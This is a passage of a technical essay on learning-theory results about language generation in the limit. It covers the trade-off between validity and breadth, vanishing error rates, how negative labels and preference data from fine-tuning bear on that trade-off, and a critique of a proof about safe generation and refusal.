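If the target is L_j, every odd number after the j-th is an error, so the learner never stops making errors. But it makes at most √t errors in its first t steps, which is at most 1% of its first 10,000 outputs and 0.1% of its first million, and the error rate tends to zero.

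*Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han et al., 2026) proves a general version of this jump for a collection of only two languages. The larger, K′, contains the even numbers, and the smaller, K, contains an evenly spread share α of them. When the adversary shows K, a learner that makes only finitely many errors can guarantee at most α/2 of K′, while one that may make infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. For example, if K is every third even number, α is 1/3 and coverage rises from 1/6 to 5/6.

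Their learner also takes its risks at steps 1, 4, 9 and so on, when it prints the smallest unused string that belongs to at least one candidate still consistent with the examples. At all other steps it prints the smallest unused string that belongs to every such candidate. If the target is K′, it makes no errors and gains the extra coverage. If the target is K, it gains nothing from the risky steps and makes infinitely many errors. Because it cannot distinguish the two cases, it can get the extra coverage when the target is K′ only by making those errors when the target is K.

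Learners that make infinitely many errors, but more rarely, don't reach an intermediate level of coverage. Taking the risks only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would mean at most 20 errors in the first million steps, and coverage would still reach 1 − α/2, only more slowly. Although Li and colleagues wrote about computer-generated mathematics, where the errors are provable but worthless statements, this proof doesn't rely on a proof checker.

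These two languages form a finite collection, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them. The loss comes from incomplete data. Even with a finite list of possible policies for a chatbot, a strictly valid learner could lose coverage if its training data left out some allowed outputs.

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of precision and recall. Recall is the share of the target that the learner prints, which is the same as density. Precision is the long-run share of its outputs that belong to the target. A learner that makes errors only at steps that are powers of 2 has a precision of 1, even though it never stops making them.

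Their algorithm works for every countable collection. Most of the time it runs a cautious generator based on Kleinberg and Wei's, but at rare exploration steps it goes through all possible strings in order, so it eventually outputs every target string that the adversary never shows. If the adversary shows exactly a share α of the target, this gives a recall of at least 1 − α. The cautious steps separately guarantee α/3 rather than the usual α/2, because the adversary may show two strings between cautious outputs when an exploration step intervenes. The two guarantees can't be added, since both kinds of step may output the same part of the target.

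The gain is large when α, the fraction of the target that the adversary shows, is small. If the adversary shows a tenth of the target, a strictly valid learner can guarantee only 5% coverage, while the algorithm with vanishing errors guarantees 90%. The algorithm's guarantee exceeds the strictly valid learner's α/2 whenever α is below 2/3. If the adversary eventually shows everything, allowing errors does not improve on 1/2, because there are no permanently hidden strings to find.

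Strauss and colleagues also studied learners that may repeat some of the examples they have seen, as a language model does when it quotes a source. Any fixed allowance for repeats, even 1% of the output, lets the learner recover the strings that appeared as examples before it could output them. The table gives the coverage that learners can guarantee for every countable collection, except where it names the two-language case.

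| Share of the target shown | May the learner repeat examples? | Finitely many errors | Infinitely many errors at a vanishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| α | No | α/2 | The larger of 1 − α and α/3; 1 − α/2 in the two-language case |
| All | Some of the time | 1 | 1 |
| α | Some of the time | α | 1 |

The last row removes the effect of the race and shows most clearly how strict validity can limit coverage. With incomplete examples, a learner that must eventually stop making errors may never cover more than the share it was shown, while one whose error rate only tends to zero can cover everything. Near-perfect validity may therefore reduce coverage very little.

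A vanishing error rate is still a weak safety guarantee, and it may not be enough if a single harmful output matters. The exploration steps that find every hidden valid string also produce every invalid one. In the nested example with target L_j, the learner that explores at the square-numbered steps eventually prints every invalid odd number.

Allowing more errors does not always increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines the error rate as the long-run share of steps at which the output is wrong, taking the upper limit if the share fluctuates. It finds that for some collections, no learner can succeed with finitely many errors, but one can succeed with infinitely many at a rate of zero. For every β above 0 and up to 1, another collection requires an error rate of exactly β. The paper also shows that for every density α from 0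 to 1/2 and every such β, some collection allows density α at error rate β, but no lower error rate at any density and no higher density at any error rate.

This strict hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be put in a list, even an infinite one. For example, if any infinite set of integers may be the target, the adversary can avoid showing any number the learner has printed, so the learner is never right. Every countable collection allows density 1/2 with finitely many errors when the examples are complete. Any set of policies that developers could write down as finite texts or programs is countable, so the hierarchy does not limit a learner choosing among such policies.

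### Gaps in one region

A learner can have a high lower density and still leave large local gaps. Kleinberg and Wei give the example of a learner that covers every positive integer except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k. The gap that starts at 1,048,576 is 21 numbers long, and later gaps are longer. But the share of integers up to n that fall in gaps shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the learner's density is 1.

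Gaps of this kind could matter for a language model. Models represent texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a gap there could be a topic or style that the model neglects. To detect such gaps, Kleinberg and Wei use *lower Banach density*, which looks at every large region instead of only the first n strings:

lim inf (|R ∩ K| → ∞) |O ∩ K ∩ R| / |K ∩ R|.

In one dimension, R is any interval, and in higher dimensions it is any box with sides parallel to the axes. In the example above, this density is zero because some arbitrarily long intervals contain nothing the learner printed.

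For some countable collections, every valid learner must leave such gaps, even when the adversary eventually shows the whole target. A later paper by Kleinberg and Wei, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, explains how the gaps arise in one dimension. A chain of ever smaller candidate languages divides the target into layers, each containing the strings that drop out at one step down the chain. A cautious learner prints from a layer only after an example has ruled out the smaller languages below that layer. The adversary can supply that example by taking the layer's first string, so within any interval the learner can secure at most half of each layer, rounded down. For an interval of 100 strings, the learner can get 50 if they all fall in one layer but may get none if each falls in a separate layer.

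Full breadth is impossible in the nested example, but a learner can still avoid these gaps. It can do so if we can empty the collection in finitely many rounds, each time removing every language that has a tell-tale relative to the languages that remain. In the nested example, the first round removes every L_j. Only N is left, so it now has a tell-tale and the second round removes it. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for collections of this kind, which they describe as having finite Cantor–Bendixson rank, one learner can cover half of the target in every large interval.

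The later paper gives the exact best value, b(K), for every target K in one dimension. b(K) can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and a single learner can achieve the best value for every target in a collection. A learner that knew the target could reach 1/2, so the difference between b(K) and 1/2 is the coverage a learner loses by having to stay valid without knowing the target. Ordinary lower density does not reflect this loss.

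In two or more dimensions, a learner that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer must choose which possible targets matter most. Higher dimensions also allow long, thin boxes that contain few target strings, which can force the density to zero even when the learner knows the target. The paper therefore also studies a version that ignores boxes with too few target strings for their size. Both papers on local breadth consider only learners that eventually stop making errors, so they do not establish whether allowing errors at a vanishing rate would close these gaps in coverage.

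### When and how often a string appears

A string counts towards density no matter how late the learner prints it. In the nested example, suppose again that the target is N, the adversary shows only even numbers, and the learner prints the k-th odd number at step k². After a million steps, the adversary and the learner may have used the even numbers up to about 4 million, but the learner has printed only the first 1,000 odd numbers, so it has covered about a quarter of the first 4 million integers. Its coverage of that range reaches 3/4 only at step 4 trillion, when it prints the last odd number in the range.

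*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the i-th string of the target a deadline D(i) and counts the string only if the learner prints it in time. The paper proves that for some collections, every learner that eventually stops making errors has density zero whatever the deadlines are, even when the adversary shows the whole target.

One such collection contains N and, for each j, the language made up of the numbers from 1 to j and all powers of 2. The adversary chooses N but for a long time shows only numbers from one of the smaller languages. A valid learner must eventually print only numbers from that language, almost all of which are powers of 2. By the time the adversary shows a number outside that language, the deadlines for most of the smaller integers have passed. The adversary then repeats this with larger and larger values of j.

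A vanishing error rate can restore the optimal density of 1/2 if the deadlines D(i) grow faster than in proportion to i. Deadlines that grow only in proportion to i are too early for any learner whose error rate vanishes. With D(i) = i², for example, a vanishing error rate is high enough if its ratio to 1/√t grows without limit. If the rate becomes negligible compared with 1/√t, the guaranteed density is zero again. Deadlines therefore limit how rare the errors can be, whereas without deadlines any infinite number of errors was enough.

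Even with deadlines, a string counts in full after it has appeared once. Density therefore doesn't measure how likely a string is at any given moment. In the nested example, the learner's odd numbers around step one million are about 2,000 steps apart. Only about one in 200 samples of ten consecutive outputs there would contain an odd number, although over the whole run the learner prints every odd number and only about half of the even ones.

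## What changes when the learner also sees bad examples

The impossibility theorem assumes that the learner sees only strings from the target language. Theorists still work mostly under this assumption. In November 2026, for example, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* again studied what a learner can generate "from positive examples alone". But chatbot developers also collect answers that people rejected, programs that failed their tests and replies that broke a safety policy. If these count as negative examples, the theorem's conditions do not hold for fine-tuning, and the argument from the theorem to lost variety fails at its third premise.

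### Complete labels

Gold also studied a learner that sees every string in the domain, each correctly labelled "in" or "out". If the target in the nested example is L_2, which contains the even numbers plus 1 and 3, positive examples never rule out N. But a complete labelled list eventually includes 5 with the label "out", which rules out N and every L_j from L_3 onwards. The "in" label on 3 rules out L_1, so only L_2 remains.

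If the target is N, no "out" label ever appears, but the learner can never be sure that none will. It can still guess N as long as no label contradicts it. If some of the L_j come before N on the list of candidates, the "in" labels of larger odd numbers eventually rule them out. In either case the learner settles on the right language, and it achieves both validity and full breadth by offering all of that language's unseen members.

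The adversary's earlier strategy no longer works. The adversary pretended that the target was L_1, waited until the learner stopped offering 3, and then showed 3 as a member. Now the learner can keep offering 3 until it sees 3 labeled "out". After showing that label, the adversary cannot choose a target that contains 3. If it never labels 3, its list is incomplete.

Gold's method, already used in the reduction to identification, finds the target in this way for every countable collection. From this, Kalavasis and colleagues concluded that a learner given both positive and negative examples can achieve validity and full breadth together for every countable collection, with or without tell-tales. They also proved that if the labelled examples are drawn at random and every string of the domain has some chance of appearing, the learner's chance of naming a wrong language after n examples is at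 most C·e^(−cn), where C and c depend on the distribution.

Kalavasis and colleagues use these results to suggest that post-training feedback could limit mode collapse as well as hallucination. On their reading, the trade-off applies to a model trained on text alone, and feedback can remove it. A fine-tuned model could then become more valid without losing any valid outputs, which is the opposite of the simple inference that a fine-tuned model has to give up breadth.

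Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about a different task. Their detector sees examples from K, may ask whether a language model can produce particular strings, and must eventually decide whether the model ever produces anything outside K. With only positive examples, a detector can do this for exactly those collections that are identifiable in the limit. With every string labeled as in or out of K, it can do this for every countable collection, by reporting no errors until it sees a string labeled "out" that the model can produce. They likewise compare positive examples to pretraining, and they take their result as support for feedback from human experts.

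Both positive results assume a label for every string in the domain, which no developer could supply. In the nested example, the learner needs only a guarantee that at least one odd number will be labeled "out" whenever the target is not N. An "out" label for 2m + 1 leaves only the languages L_1 to L_m, and positive examples can identify the target among these finitely many candidates. The number of negative examples therefore matters less than whether they rule out the candidates that are too large.

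### Questions about single strings

A learner might choose a string and ask whether it belongs to K instead of waiting for labels. Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced such membership queries into the study of generation. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, found that the value of these queries depends on whether the learner can keep making them.

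Queries limited to a fixed maximum number do not extend the range of collections from which a learner can generate in the limit. The proof replaces the true answers with guesses. At each step, the learner reruns its whole history and answers each query "yes" if the string has already appeared among the examples and "no" otherwise. A wrong "no" lasts only until the adversary shows that string. Correcting it may change later queries, but because their number is limited, these changes eventually stop. From then on, the learner acts as though it had received true answers.

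Bai and colleagues state this theorem for generation without breadth, but the argument does not depend on what the learner outputs, so a fixed number of queries cannot make full breadth compatible with validity either. In the nested example, a learner with 100 questions might ask about the first 100 odd numbers and receive "yes" every time. The target could still be N or any L_j from L_100 onwards.

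A learner that may ask one question at every step can identify every countable collection, because it can ask about the strings of the domain in order and so build Gold's complete list itself. In the nested example with target L_j, asking about every number up to 2j + 1 rules out every other candidate, however the adversary orders the examples.

Any real training run makes finitely many checks, but it also uses finitely many examples, so the checks may still be useful despite the result on limited queries. But the result means that a batch of labels collected only once may leave open a boundary that no number of further positive examples can settle.

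Unlimited questions do not guarantee that the learner will know when it has finished. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) call generation *certifiable* if the learner can eventually establish that its current output is valid for every candidate that fits what it has seen. They study this because developers must decide when a model is ready for use. They found that when the learner can ask questions, requiring its output to settle adds no further restriction, but requiring a certificate does.

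In the nested example, if the target is N, a learner with unlimited questions eventually outputs all of N. It can certify the even numbers at any time, but it can never certify all of N, because the next odd number it asks about might be "out". A developer who required proof of validity before release would therefore have to give up breadth here, even with perfect answers to every question.

### Pairs with one member in the target

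Some feedback compares two strings. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees unordered pairs. Exactly one string in each pair belongs to K, but the learner isn't told which. The adversary must include every member of K in some pair, though it can leave out non-members. Every candidate must exclude at least one string, because a candidate containing every string would have no such pairs.

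For identification from error-free data, pairs are less useful than positive examples, even though every pair contains a non-member. Any countable collection that a learner can identify from pairs is also identifiable from positive examples, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the only candidates are the odd numbers and the even numbers. A single positive example is enough to identify the target, while the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on always fit both candidates.

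We can apply this to the nested example by adding 0 to the domain but to none of the candidate languages. The adversary can then pair every member of K with 0. The learner already knows that 0 is outside K, so all it learns from the pair {0, 4} is that 4 is in K. It learns no more than it would from positive examples, so full breadth remains incompatible with validity. Labeling the member of each pair would not help, because the learner can already identify it.

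Knowing which string in each pair is preferred is therefore not enough to make the pairs useful as negative examples. The rejected string must lie outside K, and at least some rejected strings must belong to candidates that are too large.

### A checker for a larger set

Suppose the learner can ask a perfect checker any number of questions about whether a string belongs to F, a set that contains K along with other strings. *Flood and Harvest*, the source of the earlier result that rare errors increase coverage, uses this model for computer-generated mathematics. F contains the statements that a proof checker accepts, and K contains those worth proving.

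In the nested example, let the domain be all integers and let the checker accept the positive ones. It correctly rejects −3, −7 and infinitely many other numbers, but it accepts 5 whether the target is L_2 or N, so it does not help the learner choose between them. The paper proves more generally that, among candidates with the same F, a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth if and only if every candidate has a tell-tale, which is the same condition as without a checker. If the candidates have different sets F, the checker's answers can help the learner identify the real F, but they do not help after that.

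With the checker, the learner can achieve the weaker goal of covering all of K without ever leaving F. It does this by offering every unseen string that the checker accepts. For some collections, no learner can guarantee this without a checker. In the nested example with target L_2, the learner with the checker still offers 5, 7, 9 and later odd numbers, but never a negative number. In mathematics, its errors would be worthless theorems rather than false ones.

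*Flood and Harvest* adds that a single negative example inside F would remove the obstacle to breadth. This is true in the nested example, where any excluded odd number is enough, but not for every collection. F may also contain strings that no candidate includes, and a label for one of those gives the learner no new information.

### What fine-tuning data establish

The demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, including refusals, are positive examples. A demonstrated refusal shows one acceptable answer to a harmful request but doesn't label any of the compliant answers as bad. A developer who used only demonstrations would be close to the theorem's setting.

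Each preference pair contains a chosen answer and a rejected one, but the rejected answer may be valid and only less popular. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the case of a person with no strong preference between two synonyms. If that person has to choose, one synonym still enters the data as the rejected answer. Similarly, a rater asked for a reputed job might choose "data scientist" over "teacher". If training treats "teacher" as a negative example, the model loses a valid answer because of a wrong label, not because validity required the loss. The chosen answer can also be invalid, as when both answers are false or harmful.

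Even complete and perfectly accurate preferences would not show where K ends. RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer x to answer y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Adding the same number to every score leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine how high an answer must score to be acceptable.

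In the nested example, suppose people rank all the even numbers equally at the top, followed by 1, 3, 5 and so on. Whichever candidate is the target, every member of it ranks above every non-member. Because the ranking is the same for every candidate, a learner that knew all of it still couldn't distinguish L_2 from N. The proof that validity and full breadth are incompatible therefore still applies.

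Judgements of single answers come closer to Gold's labels. In the reward that Latif and colleagues designed, for example, a judge model grades each answer to a harmful request. A rater might also reject a reply because it gives instructions for making a poison. If the written policy defines K and the rater applies it correctly, that reply is a true negative, regardless of the other answer in the pair.

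Such examples cover only part of what a policy forbids. Suppose K combines separate rules for questions about weapons and about fraud, and the possible rules on each topic have the structure of the nested example. Labelled answers about weapons can determine the weapons rules, but they give no information about the fraud rules. Adding more labelled answers about weapons would not help, just as the checker could reject any number of negative integers without helping the learner decide about 5.

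Code provides clearer negative examples. A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test is right, a program that fails it is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, because the program may fail on other inputs or contain a security flaw. Tests therefore usually check membership in a set F that is larger than K. The two sets are equal only when the developers require nothing beyond passing the tests.

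Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles a long series of membership queries. The model writes an answer, and the test shows whether it belongs to K. This is the part of fine-tuning that best fits the positive result of Kalavasis and colleagues. However, Bai and colleagues' learner works through the whole domain in order, while reinforcement learning checks only what the model happens to write. In the nested example, a model that never tries an odd number would get no feedback on whether odd numbers are allowed, so its output would stay narrow even though the checker could have shown which other answers were valid.

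### Wrong labels

Real labels also contain errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data can carry over raters' biases, such as a liking for long or confident answers, and that AI judges have systematic errors of their own. A majority vote over repeated labels can correct most mistakes if raters make them independently, but it doesn't help when the raters share a bias.

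Most formal results on noise concern positive examples with some strings from outside K mixed in, and many consider only generation without breadth. For countable collections, generation remains possible with any finite number of wrong strings. Bai and colleagues showed that for some uncountable collections, a single wrong string makes it impossible. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, studied learners that must become valid by a time that does not depend on the order of the examples. A single wrong string again makes this impossible for some collections that would otherwise allow it, but any collection that allows it with one wrong string also allows it with any finite number.

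Breadth is more fragile. The density results showed that infinitely many wrong examples, however rare, can remove the guarantee of positive density unless the examples arrive roughly from easy to hard. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore suggest that curriculum learning, which orders training data by difficulty, may help models handle errors in web text.

These theorems do not cover errors in a complete labelled list, but the nested example shows that such errors can reduce breadth. Suppose at most one label is wrong, and the list marks 1 and every even number "in" and everything else "out". The target could be L_1, with no wrong labels, or L_2, with a wrong label for 3. To be valid in both cases, the learner must leave out 3, so it misses one valid string if the target is L_2.

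Errors that never stop can make the learner lose far more of the target language, even if they become very rare. Suppose the list shows the k-th odd number at step k² and the even numbers, in order, at all other steps. It labels 1 and every even number "in" and all other odd numbers "out". All these labels are correct for L_1. If the target is N, 99 of the first 10,000 labels are wrong, and the share of wrong labels keeps shrinking towards zero. A learner that becomes valid for L_1 must eventually stop offering every odd number above 1. If the target is N, the learner then loses half of the target language, although almost all the labels were right.

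Every error in that list is a valid string labelled "out". Preference data produce the same kind of error whenever training treats a valid but less popular answer as a negative example. If raters consistently reject one valid style of answer, collecting more of their judgements will not restore that style.

In some cases, pairs make errors easier to detect. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* considers candidates that each contain every number except one. If one positive example may be wrong, a list of all the numbers fits every candidate, so the learner can't identify the target. But every correct pair includes the missing number. If 3 is missing, the correct pairs are {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on, while a wrong pair such as {5, 6} leaves out 3. By counting how many pairs leave out each number, the learner can identify the target despite any finite number of wrong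 pairs. If the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, then for any two candidates, some sequence of pairs fits both.

### Where the third premise holds

The third premise holds for only some fine-tuning data. The theorem's obstacle remains when developers use only demonstrations, when they use comparisons consistent with every possible policy, or when their negative examples miss the strings on which those policies differ. It disappears when developers keep getting accurate labels for those strings, as they can when tests fully define what counts as correct. Safety training usually combines demonstrations, preferences and judgements against a policy, so knowing that a model learned from feedback is not enough to tell whether the theorem applies. If the theorem did explain a particular loss of variety, adding accurate labels for answers near the policy's boundary should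 let the model recover valid answers without producing more violations.

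## Avoiding a harmful subset and knowing when to refuse

In the theorems so far, an output is wrong only if it lies outside the target language. A safety policy also forbids some outputs that would otherwise be good answers, such as accurate instructions for making a poison. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) modeled this second kind of error in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*. Their learner must avoid harmful strings and must refuse when no safe strings remain. They concluded correctly that no learner can do this in general, but the reduction they offer as the main proof fails. A shorter argument proves the same result and shows how much of the difficulty comes from the requirement to refuse.

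### Two labelled lists

The adversary now picks a target language K and a harmful language H, each from its own list of candidates. The two languages may overlap. The adversary shows strings from both, labeling those from K with 1 and those from H with 0. Every member of each language eventually appears with that language's label, so a string in both eventually appears with both labels.

The safe strings are those in K but outside H, written K \ H. If there are infinitely many, the learner must eventually print only safe strings that it has not yet seen. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually print the refusal symbol ⊥ at every step, because the adversary eventually shows every safe string and leaves nothing new to print.

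For example, let K be N and H be L_2 from the nested example. Then 1, 3 and all the even numbers are harmful, so the learner must eventually print only odd numbers from 5 upwards. If H is instead N, every number is harmful and the learner must refuse.

Examples of H are negative examples for the safe set, and with complete labels a learner could identify any target. But these labels are incomplete, because strings outside both K and H never appear and the label 1 does not mark a string as safe. The adversary can show 2 as a member of K long before it shows 2 as harmful. A learner that took 2 for a safe string would discard the correct safe set, {5, 7, 9, …}. The obvious adaptation of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore fails, since it requires that no example rule out the correct candidate.

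In *Flood and Harvest*, the learner also had too few negative examples, because the proof checker rejected false statements but not worthless ones. Li and colleagues call safe generation the opposite task, because the learner must avoid an unknown subset rather than generate from one.

### Why a learner cannot identify the safe set

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first asked whether a learner can name the safe set when it is on the list of candidates. They proved that this is impossible, using cases in which K is always the set of all integers. H contains zero, the positive even numbers, and either all the negative integers or only those down to some −a.

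The adversary starts by treating every negative integer as safe. If the learner guesses the matching safe set, which consists of the positive odd numbers and all the negative integers, the adversary labels −1 harmful. When the learner corrects its guess, the adversary labels −2 harmful, and so on. If at some stage the learner never guesses the matching set, the adversary keeps the current harmful set H and the learner is never right. Otherwise the adversary eventually labels every negative integer harmful, so the safe set is just the positive odd numbers, and the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

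The learner in this result lacks confirmation that any integer is safe. The paper attributes the result mainly to missing negative examples, meaning strings that are neither safe nor harmful, but its construction contains no such strings. K includes every integer, so any integer that is not safe is harmful, and the adversary eventually labels it. Naming the safe set here amounts to naming H from positive examples of H, and as in the nested example, the largest candidate for H has no tell-tale.

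### The claimed reduction from identification

The paper's central theorem states that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Its proof assumes a safe generator that always works and uses it to identify a target K from positive examples alone:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples so far.
2. Compare the remaining candidates in pairs. To test whether A lies inside B, list strings from both, treat A as the target and B as the harmful language, and run the safe generator. If A lies inside B, nothing is safe and the generator refuses.
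3. Sort the candidates so that each comes before any larger one that contains it.
4. Guess the first candidate in the sorted list.

In the proof, any candidate that strictly contains K stays on the list forever, but the sorting keeps it behind K. Any candidate ahead of K lacks some string in K, so an example eventually removes it, which leaves K first.

This requires a time by which all the necessary removals and comparisons have happened, which the proof takes to be the maximum of several times. One of these is the time after which the safe generator compares every pair correctly. But a guarantee in the limit gives each pair and each list its own time, and new pairs arrive at every step, so there may be no single time that works for all of them.

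The proof has a second problem, even if every comparison is correct from the start. It also takes the maximum of the times at which examples remove the candidates ahead of K. In the nested example, suppose the target is N, the candidates are ordered N, L_1, L_2, ..., and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, .... After ten examples, the remaining candidates among the first ten are N and L_5 to L_9. The algorithm guesses L_5 because it is the smallest. The next example, 11, removes L_5, so the algorithm guesses L_6.

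In general, L_j drops out when the adversary shows 2j + 1, so the removal times are 3, 5, 7 and so on, with no maximum. From the second step on, the algorithm always guesses some L_j and never N. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already observed that a learner that names languages can never know that its current guess is right and must keep moving down the list. Here each move can bring in another candidate smaller than K.

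Better sorting would not help, because the algorithm runs the safe generator only on strings it took from known candidates. From the results, it can learn only how those candidates relate to one another, and Angluin's theorem already applies to learners that know all such relations. The earlier reduction by Kalavasis and colleagues instead trains the generator on examples of the unknown target, so the generator's support carries information about that target.

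There are also direct counterexamples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove their result for a relaxed task, in which the learner may print anything when it should refuse. Suppose K and H both come from the nested example. The safe set is infinite only when K is N and H is some L_j. A learner that always prints the smallest odd number above everything shown so far eventually passes 2j − 1, so it succeeds at the relaxed task even though no learner can identify every language in this collection.

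Even with the duty to refuse restored, the claim does not hold for every collection. In the one-missing example, whose languages are N and N without a single number, K \ H contains at most one number. A learner that always refuses is therefore always right, even though the collection is not identifiable. The paper sets aside cases where K \ H is finite in its reduction, but its definition of the task includes them.

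The theorem holds if it concerns a learner that solves every safe generation problem, but only because no such learner exists, and the reduction does not prove that none exists. No revised version of the January 2026 paper seems to have appeared, so the gap remains.

Fast-growing fields often contain errors of this kind. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) took results from 30 papers on generation in the limit and translated them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They found that a published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju relied on a false intermediate claim, and they repaired it with a weaker claim that was still enough to prove the theorem. They marked 14 of the 405 claims they catalogued as inconsistent or contradicted as stated. They do not discuss the safe-generation reduction.

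### A direct argument about refusal

Let K be N, and let H be either N or one of the L_j. The learner may know all this in advance. If H is L_j, the odd numbers above 2j − 1 are safe and the learner must eventually print them. If H is N, it must eventually refuse. Take any learner that succeeds whenever H is one of the L_j.

The adversary shows the positive integers in order with the label 1. Alongside them, it lists 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on as harmful, as though H were L_1. If it continued forever, H would be L_1, so at some step the learner must print a number instead of refusing. The adversary then labels 3 harmful and continues as though H were L_2, until the learner again prints a number. It then labels 5 harmful, and so on, adding at least one new even number in each phase.

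In the end, the adversary has labelled every positive integer harmful, so H is N and the learner should have settled on refusing. But the learner printed a number in every phase. Always refusing would be correct for N but wrong for every L_j, so no learner succeeds in all cases.

The opposite failure can occur even when the learner is given the exact set of harmful strings. Let H be the even numbers and let K be N or one of the L_j. The learner must eventually refuse if K is L_j, because only the odd numbers up to 2j − 1 are safe, but it must answer if K is N. The adversary presents examples from L_1 until the learner refuses, then shows 3 and continues until it refuses again, then shows 5, and so on. The adversary's K is N, so the learner refuses infinitely often even though infinitely many safe numbers are available.

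In both examples, the only difficulty is knowing when to refuse. Without that requirement, the learner can again print the smallest odd number above everything shown so far. If the safe set is infinite, every number it prints from some point on is safe. If the safe set is finite or empty, any output is acceptable.

For other collections, the task remains impossible even without the requirement to refuse. Let K again be N or one of the L_j, and let H contain all the negative integers and either every positive even number or only the first few. The adversary starts as though K were L_1 and 2 were the only harmful positive number. Once it has shown 1, the only new safe numbers are the even ones from 4 upwards, so the learner must print one of them. The adversary then shows 3 as a member of K and 4 as harmful, and waits for the learner to print an even number above 4. If the adversary continues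 this way forever, K is N and every positive even number is harmful. The learner has then printed harmful numbers infinitely often, although every positive odd number was safe.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also give a direct argument of this kind that does not depend on their reduction. Both K and H may turn out to be larger than they first appear, and the examples always leave open a smaller pair with infinitely many safe strings. The learner fails even if it can ask an oracle whether one language is contained in another, so their general conclusion stands.

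These are worst cases, in which the adversary can time its examples to suit the learner's behaviour. Suppose that K is N and the adversary must list the harmful numbers in increasing order. The learner can then refuse until the list skips an odd number, which shows that H is not N, and start answering after that. The learner could also ask whether 1, 3, 5 and so on are in H, and refuse until it found one that was not. If H were N, it would correctly keep refusing.

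### Cases a learner can solve

Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out that a learner that can identify both K and H must still work out whether anything remains when it removes H from K. They prove that a computer cannot always do this by comparing N, which here includes 0, with a set that contains every positive integer, and contains 0 only if a given program halts. The difference is either {0} or empty. Both are finite, and refusing is correct in either case.

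A different example does prove the paper's point. Let K be the positive integers. For each program number e, let H_e contain the marker −e, every positive even number, and the odd number 2s − 1 whenever program e prints nothing at step s. The marker identifies H_e, and the learner can check whether a given number is harmful by running the program. But the safe set is infinite exactly when the program prints infinitely often, and no algorithm can determine this for every program, even if it may revise its answer finitely many times. The paper notes that a learner can succeed if it can identify both languages and has an oracle for their difference.

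The task becomes possible without identification if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. If the learner's guess for K is then too small or its guess for H is too large, it leaves out some safe strings but prints no harmful ones. The paper's algorithm therefore uses the smallest fitting candidate for K and the largest for H.

There may be no largest fitting candidate if the candidates only partly overlap. The learner can avoid this problem by taking the first candidate for H on its list that contains every harmful example so far. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of H, so the learner settles on H or on a language that contains it. Since every pair leaves infinitely many safe strings, the learner always finds something to print.

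Without that guarantee, the same caution can make the learner refuse forever. Suppose K is N, H is L_2, and N comes first on the list of harmful candidates. No harmful example ever rules out N, so the learner never identifies a safe output. It keeps refusing even though every odd number from 5 up is allowed.

The problem is also solvable when K and H share only finitely many strings, even if H is infinite. The learner can ignore the harmful labels and run Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm on K. The adversary eventually shows every shared string as a member of K, and from then on no unseen string of K is harmful. This works only because the learner is not allowed to repeat strings it has seen. A chatbot has no such rule, so it could repeat a harmful answer from its training data.

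Anastasopoulos and colleagues take this case as a sign that narrow definitions of safety are achievable, and they warn that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable. But a broad definition does not by itself explain the failures above. If the learner knew that H was N, it could refuse. When the learner knew that H was exactly the even numbers, the task was still impossible because the learner could not tell how much of K lay outside H.

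### The refusal symbol and a chatbot's refusals

The model has no prompts, so ⊥ means that the whole language contains nothing that is both new and safe, whereas a chatbot can decline one request and answer the next. One could apply the model to a single request by letting K be the set of acceptable answers, but the learner would then need an endless list of examples for that request alone.

A chatbot can also nearly always say something safe, such as why it will not help. If every candidate for K includes infinitely many such replies and no candidate for H includes any, the safe set is always infinite and the learner can succeed by producing only those replies.

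Harm is also fixed in the model, where a string either belongs to H or does not. For a chatbot, whether an answer is harmful may depend on who asks and why. Because of these differences, the argument cannot predict how often a chatbot will refuse. It does suggest that examples of harmful answers, however many, can leave open whether any answer is allowed. A learner also needs evidence that some answers near the boundary are acceptable. Rewards for helping with harmless requests, such as the one Latif and colleagues designed, can provide that evidence.

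The model also does not measure breadth. The learner needs only one new safe string at each step, so it can succeed while covering almost none of the safe set. In the example where K is N and H is N or one of the L_j, safety does not reduce breadth. A learner can offer every unseen odd number above the largest odd number labelled harmful. If H is L_j, this learner eventually offers every unseen safe number and no harmful one. It fails only if H is N, when it should refuse.

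## Possible outputs and likely outputs

Breadth depends only on a generator's support, the set of answers it can produce, but a sample of ten or sixteen answers mostly shows which ones are likely. The fourth premise therefore conflates measured diversity with breadth.

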